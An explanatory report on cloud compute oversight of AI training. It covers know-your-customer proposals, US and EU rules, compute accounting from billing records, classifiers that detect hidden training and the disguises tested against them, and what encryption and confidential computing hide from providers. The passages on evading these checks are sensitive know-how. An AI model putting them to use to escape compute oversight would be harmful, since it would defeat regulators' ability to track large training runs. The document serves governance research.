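# Federated learning, self-managed encryption and the limits of cloud compute oversight

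## Cloud compute oversight and the two ways around it

Cloud compute oversight means using cloud companies to find out who is training large AI models. It is a branch of compute governance, which regulates AI through the processing work, or compute, that goes into it. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. Many developers rent those chips from cloud companies, or compute providers, which know whom they are billing and for how much. Since 2023, US officials and researchers have proposed that compute providers verify their customers' identities and report the largest training jobs to the government. A developer could weaken such a scheme by encrypting its work so that the provider cannot read it, or by spreading the work over machines in many places so that no single provider hosts much of it. Both techniques also have ordinary, lawful uses.

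### Training and the dense cluster

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input, such as the opening of a sentence, into an output, such as a prediction of the next word. Training adjusts the weights to make the predictions more accurate. At each step, a computer runs a batch of examples through the model, measures the error in the predictions, and calculates how the error would change if each weight moved slightly. The gradient is the list of these sensitivities, one per weight. The computer then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, so the weights w become w − η∇L(w), where L is the error, ∇L is its gradient and η is a small step size. A large training run repeats this step hundreds of thousands of times.

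By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. Training a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly what a top training chip of 2023 managed in practice, would need about 2,850 years. Ten thousand such chips would need about three and a half months, if they could work in sync.

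Keeping them synchronised is the hard part. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes the standard method, data parallelism, in which several copies of the model train at once on different portions of the data and then synchronise. In the traditional form, the copies exchange gradients at every step, and a gradient contains as many numbers as the model has weights. For the model above, a gradient would take up 800 gigabytes at two bytes per number, and with 16 million tokens per step, the copies would have to exchange gradients about every ten seconds. A home connection of 100 megabits per second would need almost eighteen hours to send one gradient. A model of this size also doesn't fit on one chip, so the chips that share a copy must pass intermediate results back and forth within each step.

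Developers therefore packed their chips into single large data centres and connected the chips with very fast, specialised networks. As Kryś and colleagues note, these sites appealed to regulators because they are easy to detect and a few companies own most of them.

### The cloud company as a checkpoint

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed a know-your-customer (KYC) requirement for cloud companies, modeled on the rules that require banks to establish who their clients are before serving them. At the time, no US law required cloud companies to do this before renting out advanced AI chips. Export controls restricted the sale of those chips to China, but a Chinese company could still use the same chips remotely.

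Much of the case for the scheme rests on billing records. Compute providers bill by the chip-hour, and chip-hours can be converted into operations. The run in the example would take about 25 million chip-hours. A provider could therefore use its own accounts to check whether a customer had crossed a threshold set in operations, without opening the customer's files. Egan and Heim added that rented access is reversible, because a provider can cut off a remote customer at any moment, whereas a government loses control of a chip once it lets the chip leave the country. Most cloud companies were also in the United States and subject to US law.

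Even without encryption and dispersal, the scheme had a gap from the start. A developer that trains in its own data centres, as some of the largest do, has no outside provider to report it. Egan and Heim suggested that big technology companies might keep equivalent records of their internal compute use, but left the details to further work.

### The rules from 2023 to 2026

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required developers of general-purpose models to report to the federal government if they exceeded a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, nearly three times the example above. It also directed the Secretary of Commerce to write rules for compute providers, covering foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks.

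The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, published its draft rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), on 29 January 2024. The draft combined instructions from two presidential orders. The first, issued in January 2021 in the last days of the first Trump administration, called for identity checks on foreign customers of "infrastructure as a service", the rental of basic computing capacity. The Biden order added the reports on training runs. The draft would also have required US providers to hold their foreign resellers to the same checks and pass on the resellers' reports, since customers could otherwise stay anonymous by buying through a reseller.

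According to *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a student note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, a report would have disclosed the existence of the training run and the customer's name, address, source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses. The duty applied only to runs the provider knew about and did not require it to look for others.

Deciding which models counted was harder. The draft covered models that met technical conditions set by the Secretary and also had capabilities that could aid "malicious cyber-enabled activity". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* argues that this wording could have covered every sufficiently large model. Lu objects that the draft did not explain who would judge a model's capabilities, or how. Her objection matters particularly for encryption, because a provider can count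 chip-hours from its own records but can hardly tell what a model will be able to do without looking at the model or its data.

Concerns about evasion predate the AI provisions. The department received 21 comments when it consulted on the identity checks in 2021. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, some predicted that hostile actors would be savvy enough to avoid verification.

Comments on the full draft closed on 29 April 2024. On 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, including its instruction to require the training reports. The identity checks rested on a separate 2021 order, so the revocation did not by itself end the whole proposal. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. No later final version or formal withdrawal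 is known.

The department has meanwhile used export controls to regulate remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to an overseas data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide large amounts of compute to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate who owns and controls their customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of the chips' combined speed, and notes that data centres networked to work as one count together. This threshold applies to the capacity available to a customer at any one time, whereas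 the 2023 order counted the operations in a training run. The bureau's summary of the rule mentions licences and customer checks but no duty to report training.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The model in the example would exceed that threshold. The resulting duties fall on the developer, not on the company that rents out the machines, and recent laws in several US states also place duties on developers.

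As of December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union appears to have a general rule in force that requires cloud companies to report their customers' training runs. The position elsewhere is less clear; Lu mentions only policy discussions in China that point towards compute-based measures. The argument over workarounds is therefore largely about a scheme that governments have drafted and might yet revive.

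### Hiding the work and dividing it

In a note published in the autumn of 2025, Lu mainly examines whether the US Constitution would let the government force compute providers to build a way into their customers' encrypted data. She mentions both workarounds in passing, observing that users with malicious intent would have other options, "ranging from federated learning to performing their own encryption".

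The footnote to that sentence, which cites Egan and Heim, describes people who break a large project into smaller ones, each below the reporting threshold. This is usually called structuring, a banking term for splitting a large payment to stay under a reporting limit. Engineers use "federated learning" to mean something else, a technique for training on data that cannot leave its owner. Lu's phrase is best read as shorthand for dispersal in general, which takes several forms that differ considerably in what they hide.

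Encryption and dispersal hide different things from a cloud provider. A developer that encrypts its work and keeps the keys hides the data, and perhaps the code and the model too. The work still runs on the provider's machines, and the provider still knows who is paying, how many chips the customer has and for how long. Dispersal moves the work or divides it among providers. Each provider may be able to read everything on its own machines but sees only a fraction of the run, so the total can pass a threshold even though no single share does.

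How much either method weakens oversight depends on how a government writes its rule. Encryption does little to weaken a threshold set in operations, because the evidence for that is in the billing records. It does far more to weaken a test based on what a model can do, like the one in the 2024 draft. Dispersing the training makes operations harder to count, but who owns the sites matters more than where they are. A developer that trains across five sites of one cloud company is still one customer with one account, so the company can add up the total. Five unrelated companies could do so only by sharing information.

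### Federated, distributed and decentralised training

In federated learning, many parties train a shared model without pooling their data. Each participant, such as a phone or a hospital, computes an update from its own data and sends only that update, typically to a central server that combines it with the others. The method is meant to keep data where they are, and its definition does not depend on the model's size or who owns the chips.

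Kryś and colleagues gave the other two terms their present meaning. "Distributed training" used to mean any training on more than one chip, but every leading model is now trained that way, so the old definition no longer distinguishes one from another. Kryś and colleagues reserve the term for training across physically distant pools of compute under a central coordinator. Their example is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained across several data centres. Decentralised training, in their usage, runs on machines provided by a community of contributors, with no central coordinator. Their example is INTELLECT-1, a model that the start-up Prime Intellect trained over the internet on other people's hardware.

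The second definition describes an aim more than an existing system. Kryś and colleagues acknowledged in July 2025 that no training protocol was yet fully decentralised, and if a start-up is behind a project, a regulator can at least contact the start-up. The distinction is still useful because distributed training has one responsible developer, however many buildings it uses, while a fully decentralised run might have no obvious party to hold to account or order to stop.

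Federated learning can overlap with these two categories because it is defined by where the data are stored, while they are defined by who runs the machines. A group of hospitals training one model under a single coordinator could count as both federated and distributed.

All three become more practical as the copies of a model need to communicate less. Recent low-communication methods often cut this communication by a factor of about 500, according to Kryś and colleagues. In the earlier example, that would turn a transfer every ten seconds into one about every eighty minutes. The number of operations stays roughly the same, so a developer still has to obtain the chips.

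Most people use these techniques for reasons unrelated to regulation. Companies encrypt because training data in health and finance can identify individuals, and because their models are trade secrets. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell services that keep customers' data from their own staff, and Lu notes that Google's documentation presents AI as a use for them. Developers distribute training across sites because the electricity available at any one site is limited. Kryś and colleagues put the demand of the largest runs in 2025 at well above 100 megawatts, enough for about 80,000 households, with projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Several smaller sites are easier to supply than one large one. Decentralised projects aim for open participation and a counterweight to the largest technology companies. They may also gain access to data that owners would not hand over, such as private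 conversations or car telemetry. A regulator who treated encryption or distributed training as a sign of bad intent would therefore suspect hospitals, banks and the leading AI developers.

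## What a cloud provider can see without reading a customer's data

A compute provider that never opens a customer's files still knows a good deal about the customer's work. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes what providers know, how reliable that information is and what a government could ask them to do with it. Drawing on providers' privacy policies and interviews with six commercial providers, it concludes that a provider can probably tell what kind of job a customer is running and how many operations it has used. Working out the number of operations takes little more than arithmetic. The evidence that providers can identify the kind of job was thin in 2024, and most of the important tests date from 2026.

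### Four roles for a provider

Governments already give private companies duties of this kind. Airlines must maintain security plans, keep passenger records, verify identities and refuse boarding to some travellers. Heim and colleagues proposed four similar roles for compute providers: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer.

As a securer, a cloud provider helps protect AI models from theft. The provider secures the building, the underlying hardware and the network, and the customer secures its own software and passwords. Heim and colleagues thought this arrangement was good enough against opportunistic thieves but almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hackers.

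A provider acting as a record keeper stores information about who used which machines. This requires little extra work, because providers already keep such records for billing, maintenance and fraud detection. The provider can hold the records until a regulator has a reason to request them, for instance to trace who built a model that has caused harm.

Verification takes more effort because the provider has to compare what a customer claims with what the machines are doing. For example, a customer might say it is training several small models, which no reporting rule covers, and the provider would check whether the customer's chip use fits that claim.

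A provider acting as an enforcer refuses or withdraws access. Providers already close accounts, but they cannot stop a particular model without seeing the customer's code. When Heim and colleagues wrote, no US authority explicitly required a provider to stop a foreign customer from training a model that might later be used maliciously.

All four roles depend on the provider having no stake in the outcome. Heim and colleagues pointed to the financial ties between Microsoft and OpenAI and between Amazon and Anthropic, which give the companies in each pair a reason to collude in false reports. They suggested extra outside scrutiny and whistleblower protections in such cases.

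### From the customer's name to the customer's code

A cloud provider has information about both the customer and the computing job. Of these details, the customer's name is among the easiest to fake and the bill is the hardest.

Providers already collect names, billing addresses, card details, IP addresses and the type and language of the customer's device. Customers can falsify much of this, so Heim and colleagues suggested borrowing the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on whoever ultimately owns the client company. Such checks would be far too much trouble for ordinary cloud customers, but they could be limited to the very few who rent enough chips to train a leading model.

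Billing records show what type of chip a customer rented, how many, for how long (sometimes to the second) and how the chips were connected. Heim and colleagues rated these records highly difficult or impossible for a customer to alter. The provider writes the records, and customers can use only the chips it assigns to them. Ansari (2026) reviewed 20 proposed mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and also judged billing records usable for oversight today, but cautioned that each provider holds only its own.

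At the next layer, providers monitor the cluster, the group of linked machines on which a job runs. They track its power consumption and the traffic between its machines to keep the service running reliably. They also know which machines can exchange data at high speed, and so which ones could be working on the same training run. The readings come from the provider's equipment, so a customer cannot falsify them directly. The customer can alter them by changing the job, but Heim and colleagues expected that to slow the job down, perhaps substantially.

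The chips in each machine, or node, report how busy their processing cores are and how fast data moves in and out of memory. Training tends to keep the cores steadily busy, whereas the load from answering users' requests rises and falls. Some providers collect these readings, and others could with existing tools. The readings are hard to get under "bare metal" rental, in which the customer runs all the software on the machine and the provider controls only the network. Where the provider has them, a customer can distort them only by changing the job, which makes it somewhat less efficient.

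Seeing whether a model's weights were changing in a node's memory would nearly settle whether the node was training the model or using it to answer requests, because the weights change only during training. Heim and colleagues noted that providers had no way to monitor this.

Very fine measurements can also reveal a job's contents. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) cites experiments in which researchers recovered the design and weights of neural networks, and even users' text, from physical traces of computation. A provider that measured in enough detail could no longer promise that it learned nothing about its customers' data.

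The last layer is the customer's code, training data and settings. Providers do not collect these, and their terms of service generally forbid them to look without permission, except to keep the system running or when the law compels them. A provider therefore cannot confirm what data a developer trained a model on or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. Executive Order 14110 had special reporting requirements for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. A provider could have counted the operations in such a training run but would not have known that the data was biological. Confidential computing, in which the hardware hides data from the machine's operator, might eventually let a customer prove such facts without revealing anything else. How easily a customer could fake the proof would depend on the system's design.

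### Counting operations

Heim and colleagues introduced the term "compute accounting" for estimating how many operations a customer has used. The basic calculation needs four numbers:

operations = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

The bill shows how many chips the customer rented and for how long, and the manufacturer publishes the chips' peak speed. Utilisation is the share of that peak that a job achieves. Chips lose the rest while they wait for data or for one another. A provider can assume a typical utilisation or estimate it from readings on the machines.

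Heim and colleagues estimated that a customer would need about 60,000 H100s, NVIDIA's leading training chip at the time, to reach the order's reporting threshold of 10^26 operations in 90 days at 34% utilisation. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds. At a round 10^15 operations per second, one chip would perform 10^15 × 0.34 × 7.8 × 10^6, or roughly 2.6 × 10^21 operations. Dividing 10^26 by that number gives about 38,000 chips, well short of 60,000.

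The chip's specification is not enough to fill this gap, because the speed depends on the chip's version and the number format used. NVIDIA's datasheet lists 1,979 trillion operations per second for the faster version of the H100 in the 16-bit format common in training. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut for calculations in which half of the numbers are zero. Ordinary training does not use the shortcut, so its maximum speed is half as high, just under 10^15 operations per second. The datasheet also covers a slower version of the chip and a faster 8-bit format. The table shows what each would mean for the example.

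| Chip and number format | Peak operations per second, without sparsity | Chips needed for 10^26 operations in 90 days at 34% |
|---|---|---|
| Faster H100 (SXM), 8-bit | 2.0 × 10^15 | about 19,000 |
| Faster H100 (SXM), 16-bit | 9.9 × 10^14 | about 38,000 |
| Slower H100 (PCIe), 16-bit | 7.6 × 10^14 | about 50,000 |

A count of 60,000 would require a peak of about 6.3 × 10^14, which matches neither version of the chip in either format. Heim and colleagues do not show their calculation, so the reason for the difference is unknown. Sixty thousand of the faster chips would be the right number if utilisation were about 22%, or if the run lasted 57 days. Both values are plausible but differ from the ones they stated.

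A provider that looked only at customers with 60,000 or more H100s would overlook one with 40,000, who could pass the threshold in 90 days on the stated assumptions. The order's limit for reporting clusters would also have missed some customers like this. Companies separately had to report any cluster with fast internal networking and a peak above 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. A cluster of 38,000 would have been far below that limit but could still have completed a reportable run in three months. Heim and colleagues acknowledged that the limit would miss some clusters capable of training leading models.

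Billing records are most dependable for ruling customers out. At 100% utilisation, 10^26 operations take about 28 million hours of chip time on the faster H100 in the 16-bit format, and 14 million in the 8-bit format. A customer that has bought less than 14 million hours therefore cannot have crossed the threshold on those chips in either format. At a more realistic 34% utilisation, the 16-bit run would take about 83 million hours. If a customer has bought between 14 million and 83 million hours, whether it could have crossed the threshold depends on the number format and the utilisation, which billing records don't show.

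Readings from the machines can narrow that range. Counters on the chips record the number of calculations performed, and some distinguish between number formats. Heim and colleagues thought it unusual for a provider to monitor an individual customer this closely. Memory traffic gives a rougher estimate of the number of calculations. Power use is a cruder guide because it does not rise in proportion to the work done.

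### Telling training from other work

A provider cannot tell from the total number of operations what they were for. A customer with 40,000 chips might spend three months training one large model, training dozens of small ones, or running a finished model for paying users (inference). Only the first is likely to cross a threshold that applies to a single training run. Workload classification is the attempt to tell these uses apart.

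A provider can see some of this without any special technique. Heim and colleagues expected a leading training run in 2024 to occupy tens of thousands of chips on a fast network, keep them busy at a fairly constant rate, move data between them in regular patterns and exchange little data with the internet. A provider could also ask large customers what they intend to run, compare their answers with the readings and follow up where they differ.

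For finer distinctions, researchers use a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones. Much of the early evidence comes from the MIT Supercloud, a university computing cluster. *The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (Samsi, Weiss and colleagues, 2021) published the cluster's monitoring logs, which cover processor use, memory use, file activity and physical readings. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) describes a labelled subset, containing 3,430 jobs. Heim and colleagues report that classifiers trained on these data reached 95% accuracy.

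That number measures only how well the classifiers could tell ten neural networks apart. Every labelled job was one of those ten models, and the classifiers did not have to separate training from inference, or AI from other workloads. Ansari nevertheless describes the result as identifying AI training. Heim and colleagues also cite two studies, from 2020 and 2021, that sorted high-performance computing jobs by power draw alone with broadly similar accuracy.

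They were cautious about applying any of this to commercial clouds. Researchers had mostly run the test jobs themselves, with more standardised software and datasets than real customers use. The hardware was uniform too. According to *Developing a Series of AI Challenges* (2022), the MIT cluster had 224 machines, each with two V100 chips and no other type of AI chip. That is 448 chips, about 1% as many as in the 38,000-chip example.

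Heim and colleagues also warned that a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Suppose a provider hosts 1,000 large jobs, of which ten are reportable, and its classifier is wrong 5% of the time in both directions. It would flag nine or ten of the reportable jobs and about 50 of the others, so roughly five flags in six would be false. The provider can reduce the number of false flags by first using billing records to find the customers with enough chips to reach the threshold. If there are only 20, the same error rate produces about one mistake, and the provider can ask that customer for an explanation.

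### Classifiers against disguise

Nobody in the early experiments was trying to hide anything, but a developer that wants to avoid oversight has a motive to make training look like other work. Heim and colleagues replied that disguise wastes computation, which may be prohibitively expensive on a run that costs tens of millions of dollars.

That was a prediction in 2024, when *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues) listed workload classification among the field's unsolved problems. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that nobody had yet systematically tested classifiers against deliberate evasion. Researchers published at least three such tests later that year, with measurements at the chip, at its power cable and at the electricity supply of a whole data centre.

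*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested whether a classifier could tell when a chip was training a model, using nine readings that NVIDIA chips report as standard, including power, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari sampled these readings once a second during about 1,400 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time and raised a false alarm on about 3% of other work.

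They then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to recognise them. After training on examples of a disguise, the classifier detected it every time. Disguises it had not been trained on are the better test, since a real evader would not supply examples in advance. Its detection rate against those averaged 92%, but fell to between 43% and 87% when the attacker had studied how the classifier worked.

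The classifier caught disguised jobs much more often when they ran on several chips at once, detecting at least 99.6% of these. Chips that share a training job have to exchange data, which gives an evader more activity to hide from a monitor. That is encouraging for oversight, because nobody trains a leading model on one chip. However, the largest machine in the experiment had eight chips, and a leading training run uses thousands of times as many.

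The method also depends on readings that nobody has falsified. In an ordinary cloud rental, the provider, not the customer, controls the software that reports them. A company that owns its machines could report false figures, so Rahman and Tajdari would want tamper-resistant reporting built into the chips before a government relied on the method for such machines.

Gargiulo and Kulp bypassed the chip's own reporting by clamping a probe around the power cables of a single H200, a successor to the H100, and measuring the current ten million times a second. Their classifier used five seconds of data to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models that were not in its training data. The most recognisable part of training was the weight update in each step, when the chip draws less power because the work depends more on memory speed than on calculation.

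Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four disguises, testing each with a classifier trained on the other three. The classifier caught at least 99% of cases for three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% for the fourth, depending on the model. A rule written specifically for the fourth disguise raised the rate to at least 98%, though such a rule might not catch a new disguise. Every disguise slowed training, by between 28% and 69%, so the same amount of training would take roughly 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chip-hours.

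Both experiments need access to individual chips or their cables. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines whether a meter on the power supply of a whole data centre would be enough. Such a meter would also help with developers that own their data centres. Chips that train a model together alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, and the site's power consumption rises and falls with each cycle. The rhythm drifts as individual machines slow down or heat up, so Kimpson and colleagues used an algorithm that follows it over time, a technique astronomers use to search for gravitational waves.

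With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, the algorithm detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Only one of eight kinds of disguise seriously weakened it. The strongest form of that disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods. Large runs last for months, however, and after one day the algorithm had detected 87% of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. The test would have missed nearly all of the remaining 13% however long the meter ran. In a small training experiment, the disguise required 93% more compute to reach the same result.

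These numbers are less reliable than those from the chip-level studies, because Kimpson and colleagues simulated the power readings. They based the training half of the simulation on published measurements but had to construct the inference half themselves, and they did not check it against real readings. The algorithm also detects any regular rhythm, so other repetitive work, including some large batches of inference, can trigger it. The 93% penalty comes from a model with 30 million weights, thousands of times smaller than a leading one.

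Even so, the experiments support the prediction that disguising a workload makes it less efficient, and they suggest that the loss can be large. If the 93% penalty held at full scale, the run that needed 38,000 H100s would need about 74,000. The provider would bill for all of them, so the extra chips would appear in the records that a customer is least able to falsify. The hardest customer to judge would be one with an obvious reason to rent that many chips anyway, such as a company that serves a popular model to millions of people.

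## What self-managed encryption hides and what it leaves visible

A cloud customer that doesn't want to rely only on its provider's promise not to look at its data can use self-managed encryption. The customer scrambles the data with a secret number, called a key, and keeps the key from the provider. How much this hides depends on whether the data are in storage, moving between machines, or being processed by a chip. Encrypting data in storage or on a network is routine and takes little computing power. Hiding data while a chip computes on them is much harder, and training a model consists almost entirely of such computation.

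### Stored data and who holds the key

Large cloud providers encrypt stored data by default. Lu notes that Google does this for all customer content, and that Amazon Web Services (AWS) has done it for new files in its main storage service since January 2023. Under default settings, the provider creates and holds the keys. This protects the customer's files if someone steals a disk, but the provider is still technically able to decrypt them.

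A customer can instead manage its own key within the provider's key service. The customer decides which people and programs may use the key, and can disable or destroy it. Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service overview* lists more than 40 services that accept such customer-managed keys. The key is still on the provider's equipment, so the customer relies on the provider's engineering. According to AWS's *Key stores*, the company designed its service so that nobody, including AWS employees, can retrieve a readable key or use one without the customer's permission.

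For more separation, a customer can keep the key outside the cloud. The cloud service must then send a request to an outside key manager whenever it needs the key. Google Cloud states that it never stores these external keys, even temporarily, and that customers can allow or refuse each request based on the reason given. AWS encrypts the data twice, first with its own key material and then with the external key. The customer takes on more responsibility, since a fault in its key manager can lock it out of its own data. AWS does not present external keys as more secure than its standard service, but they change who has the power to decrypt, which matters if a government asks the provider for a customer's files.

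The strictest option is to encrypt files before uploading them. AWS offers a software kit for encrypting data inside a customer's own application. If the customer encrypts the data on its own machines and never sends the key to the cloud, the provider receives only encrypted data.

None of these arrangements hides how much data there is. A saved copy of the 400-billion-weight model from the earlier example takes up at least 800 gigabytes, and encryption barely changes its size. A provider that sees a customer write files of that size every few hours can guess that the customer is training a large model.

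Much the same is true of data in transit. Customers encrypt their connections to the cloud, as web browsers do, and can encrypt the traffic between their rented machines with their own keys. The provider still has to deliver the traffic, so it sees which machines exchange data, when, and how much. The regular traffic patterns that Heim and colleagues expected from a training run would remain visible.

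### Why the key has to reach the machine

Ordinary chips cannot do useful arithmetic on ordinary encrypted data. Good encryption makes an encrypted number look random, and multiplying two such numbers gives a result with no usable relation to the product of the originals. To train a model on encrypted data, a machine must first decrypt it, which requires the key.

AWS describes the usual arrangement, called envelope encryption. The key service keeps a master key and uses it only to encrypt a second key, the data key. The system handling the data receives the data key and uses it to decrypt the data. When a customer trains a model on rented chips, that system belongs to the provider, so the data, the weights and the data key are all unencrypted in the memory of the provider's machine. The hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine among several customers, can normally read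 that memory.

A customer with an external key can prevent the provider from reading its stored files until the customer releases the key for training. After that, only the provider's policies and internal controls keep the data private. Google Cloud describes its external keys as protection for data "at rest", meaning in storage.

### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing hides data from the provider even while a chip is working on them. It relies on features that manufacturers build into their processors. Intel calls its version Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), AMD's is called SEV-SNP, and NVIDIA has offered a matching protected mode for AI chips since the H100. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, set out how the parts fit together. (Hopper is the generation of the H100 and H200, and Blackwell that of the B200 and B300.)

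The main processor first creates a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer for one customer. It encrypts the machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor never has, so the data are readable only inside the processor. The processor also detects attempts to alter the memory's contents.

An AI chip has its own memory, which needs separate protection. After the provider switches the chip into protected mode and resets it, the chip blocks outside access to the protected part of its memory. The chip keeps the data there unencrypted so that it can calculate at full speed. The barriers around the memory protect the data, as does the memory's position in the same package as the processor, where it is hard to tap.

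The link between the main processor and the AI chip is easier to tap. The driver, the program that controls the chip, therefore runs inside the customer's confidential virtual machine and sets up a secret key with the chip. They use a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties derive a shared secret over a line that others can overhear. From then on, they encrypt the data that cross the link. The data pass through a shared area of memory called a bounce buffer, which the provider can read, but the data there are encrypted.

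Attestation gives the customer evidence beyond the provider's word that the hardware is genuine. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, the company builds a private signing key into each chip during manufacture and never exposes it to software. The chip uses this key to sign a report containing fingerprints of its firmware and settings. A verification service compares the fingerprints with reference values from NVIDIA and checks similar evidence from the Intel or AMD processor. An imitation chip, or a real one with altered firmware, should fail the comparison.

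The customer releases its own decryption key last, after attestation succeeds. Its key server sends the key into the confidential virtual machine, where the customer's software decrypts the training data and the model. When the job ends, the system clears the chip's memory and destroys the keys that protected the link.

The large cloud providers sell versions of this technology. Lee, Wang and colleagues report in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) that Microsoft supports confidential virtual machines with protected NVIDIA chips. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) notes that Google documents a similar service with the H100. AWS designed its own system. According to Lu, AWS staff can maintain these machines only through a limited set of commands, none of which gives access to customers' data.

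A customer that uses confidential computing still has to trust the chip manufacturers and its own software. NVIDIA's *FLARE Confidential Federated AI* warns that a flaw or backdoor in an application can leak data from the protected area, and that timing and power consumption can also reveal information. Nertney and Mandakolathur promise protection against basic physical attacks, such as a device that records traffic on the link, but not against sophisticated ones. In 2025 researchers published physical attacks that defeated some hardware protections of this kind. Because the provider has physical access to the machines, a customer gets less assurance against a determined provider than against other customers.

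Protected mode also does not prevent the provider from cutting off the network or power, so the provider could still enforce a rule against a customer whose work it cannot read.

### What protected mode costs

Early measurements suggested that protected training would be impractical. Lee and colleagues found that protection made training on four chips take 8.7 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, a language model from 2019. In each training step, the chips pass pieces of the gradient around a ring. Each chip encrypts what it sends, decrypts what it receives and checks that nobody has altered it. Training software normally sends many small pieces so that communication can overlap with calculation, but the security steps add time for every piece. Sending fewer, larger pieces reduced the training time for GPT-2-XL to about three times that of unprotected training.

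Newer tests show far smaller slowdowns. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same jobs with and without confidential computing on one machine with eight B200s. NVIDIA, which sells the chips, published its own inference tests on the B300. The table shows lost throughput for inference and added time per step for training.

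| Job | Chips | Penalty in protected mode | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, well-configured software | B200 | about 1–3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Inference, unmodified software | one B200 | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Inference, optimised software | B300 | 1–7.5% | NVIDIA |
| Training, 41 billion weights, 16-bit | eight B200s | 13% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training, 41 billion weights, 8-bit | eight B200s | 24% | Asad and Grunseid |
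| Training, mixture-of-experts model with about 43 billion weights | eight B200s | 11% | Asad and Grunseid |

Asad and Grunseid leave the 24% out of their headline range of 10 to 13%. They recommend the 16-bit format for protected training, because communication takes up a larger share of each 8-bit step. The 8-bit format is meant to save time, but the 8-bit run was slower than the 16-bit run even without protection, so the setup may have been poorly tuned.

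The calculations hardly slow down. The delays arise where commands or data cross an encrypted link, and Asad and Grunseid wrote a small test program to locate them. Sending one command to the chip took about 3.5 microseconds normally and 15.7 in protected mode. Their imitation of a language model issued about 180 commands per step, and the delays made each step 2.4 times as long. Bundling the commands into a single package cut the slowdown to 4%. Better software can therefore remove most of the slowdown for inference on one chip.

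Encrypting the traffic between chips causes a slowdown that software cannot remove. Encryption reduced the capacity of the B200s' direct links by 10 to 18%, but the effect on performance depends on the job. In one inference test on eight chips, encryption reduced performance by 14% for answers of 256 tokens but only about 1% for answers of 2,048 tokens, because most of the traffic came from processing the question.

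A developer with a large budget can afford the 13% penalty for secrecy, but the extra compute shows up in the billing records. If the same penalty held at full scale, the run that needed 38,000 H100s would need about 43,000.

### Training on thousands of chips

Protected areas are small compared with a leading training run. In the H100's standard protected mode, a confidential virtual machine can use only one AI chip. Another mode covers all eight chips in a machine, but NVIDIA left the traffic between them unencrypted to improve performance. A customer using that mode gives up some protection but avoids the slowdown that Lee and colleagues measured. The B200 can cover eight chips and encrypt the traffic between them. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential container software, all the chips in a machine must then go to one confidential virtual machine, so the customer has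 to rent whole machines.

A larger run has to connect many protected machines, which current hardware does poorly. Large clusters normally use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write an AI chip's memory directly, but NVIDIA's operations guide (2025) lists it as unsupported in protected mode. Data going to another machine must instead pass through the main processor, over an encrypted link that carried about 10 gigabytes a second in Asad and Grunseid's bulk-transfer test.

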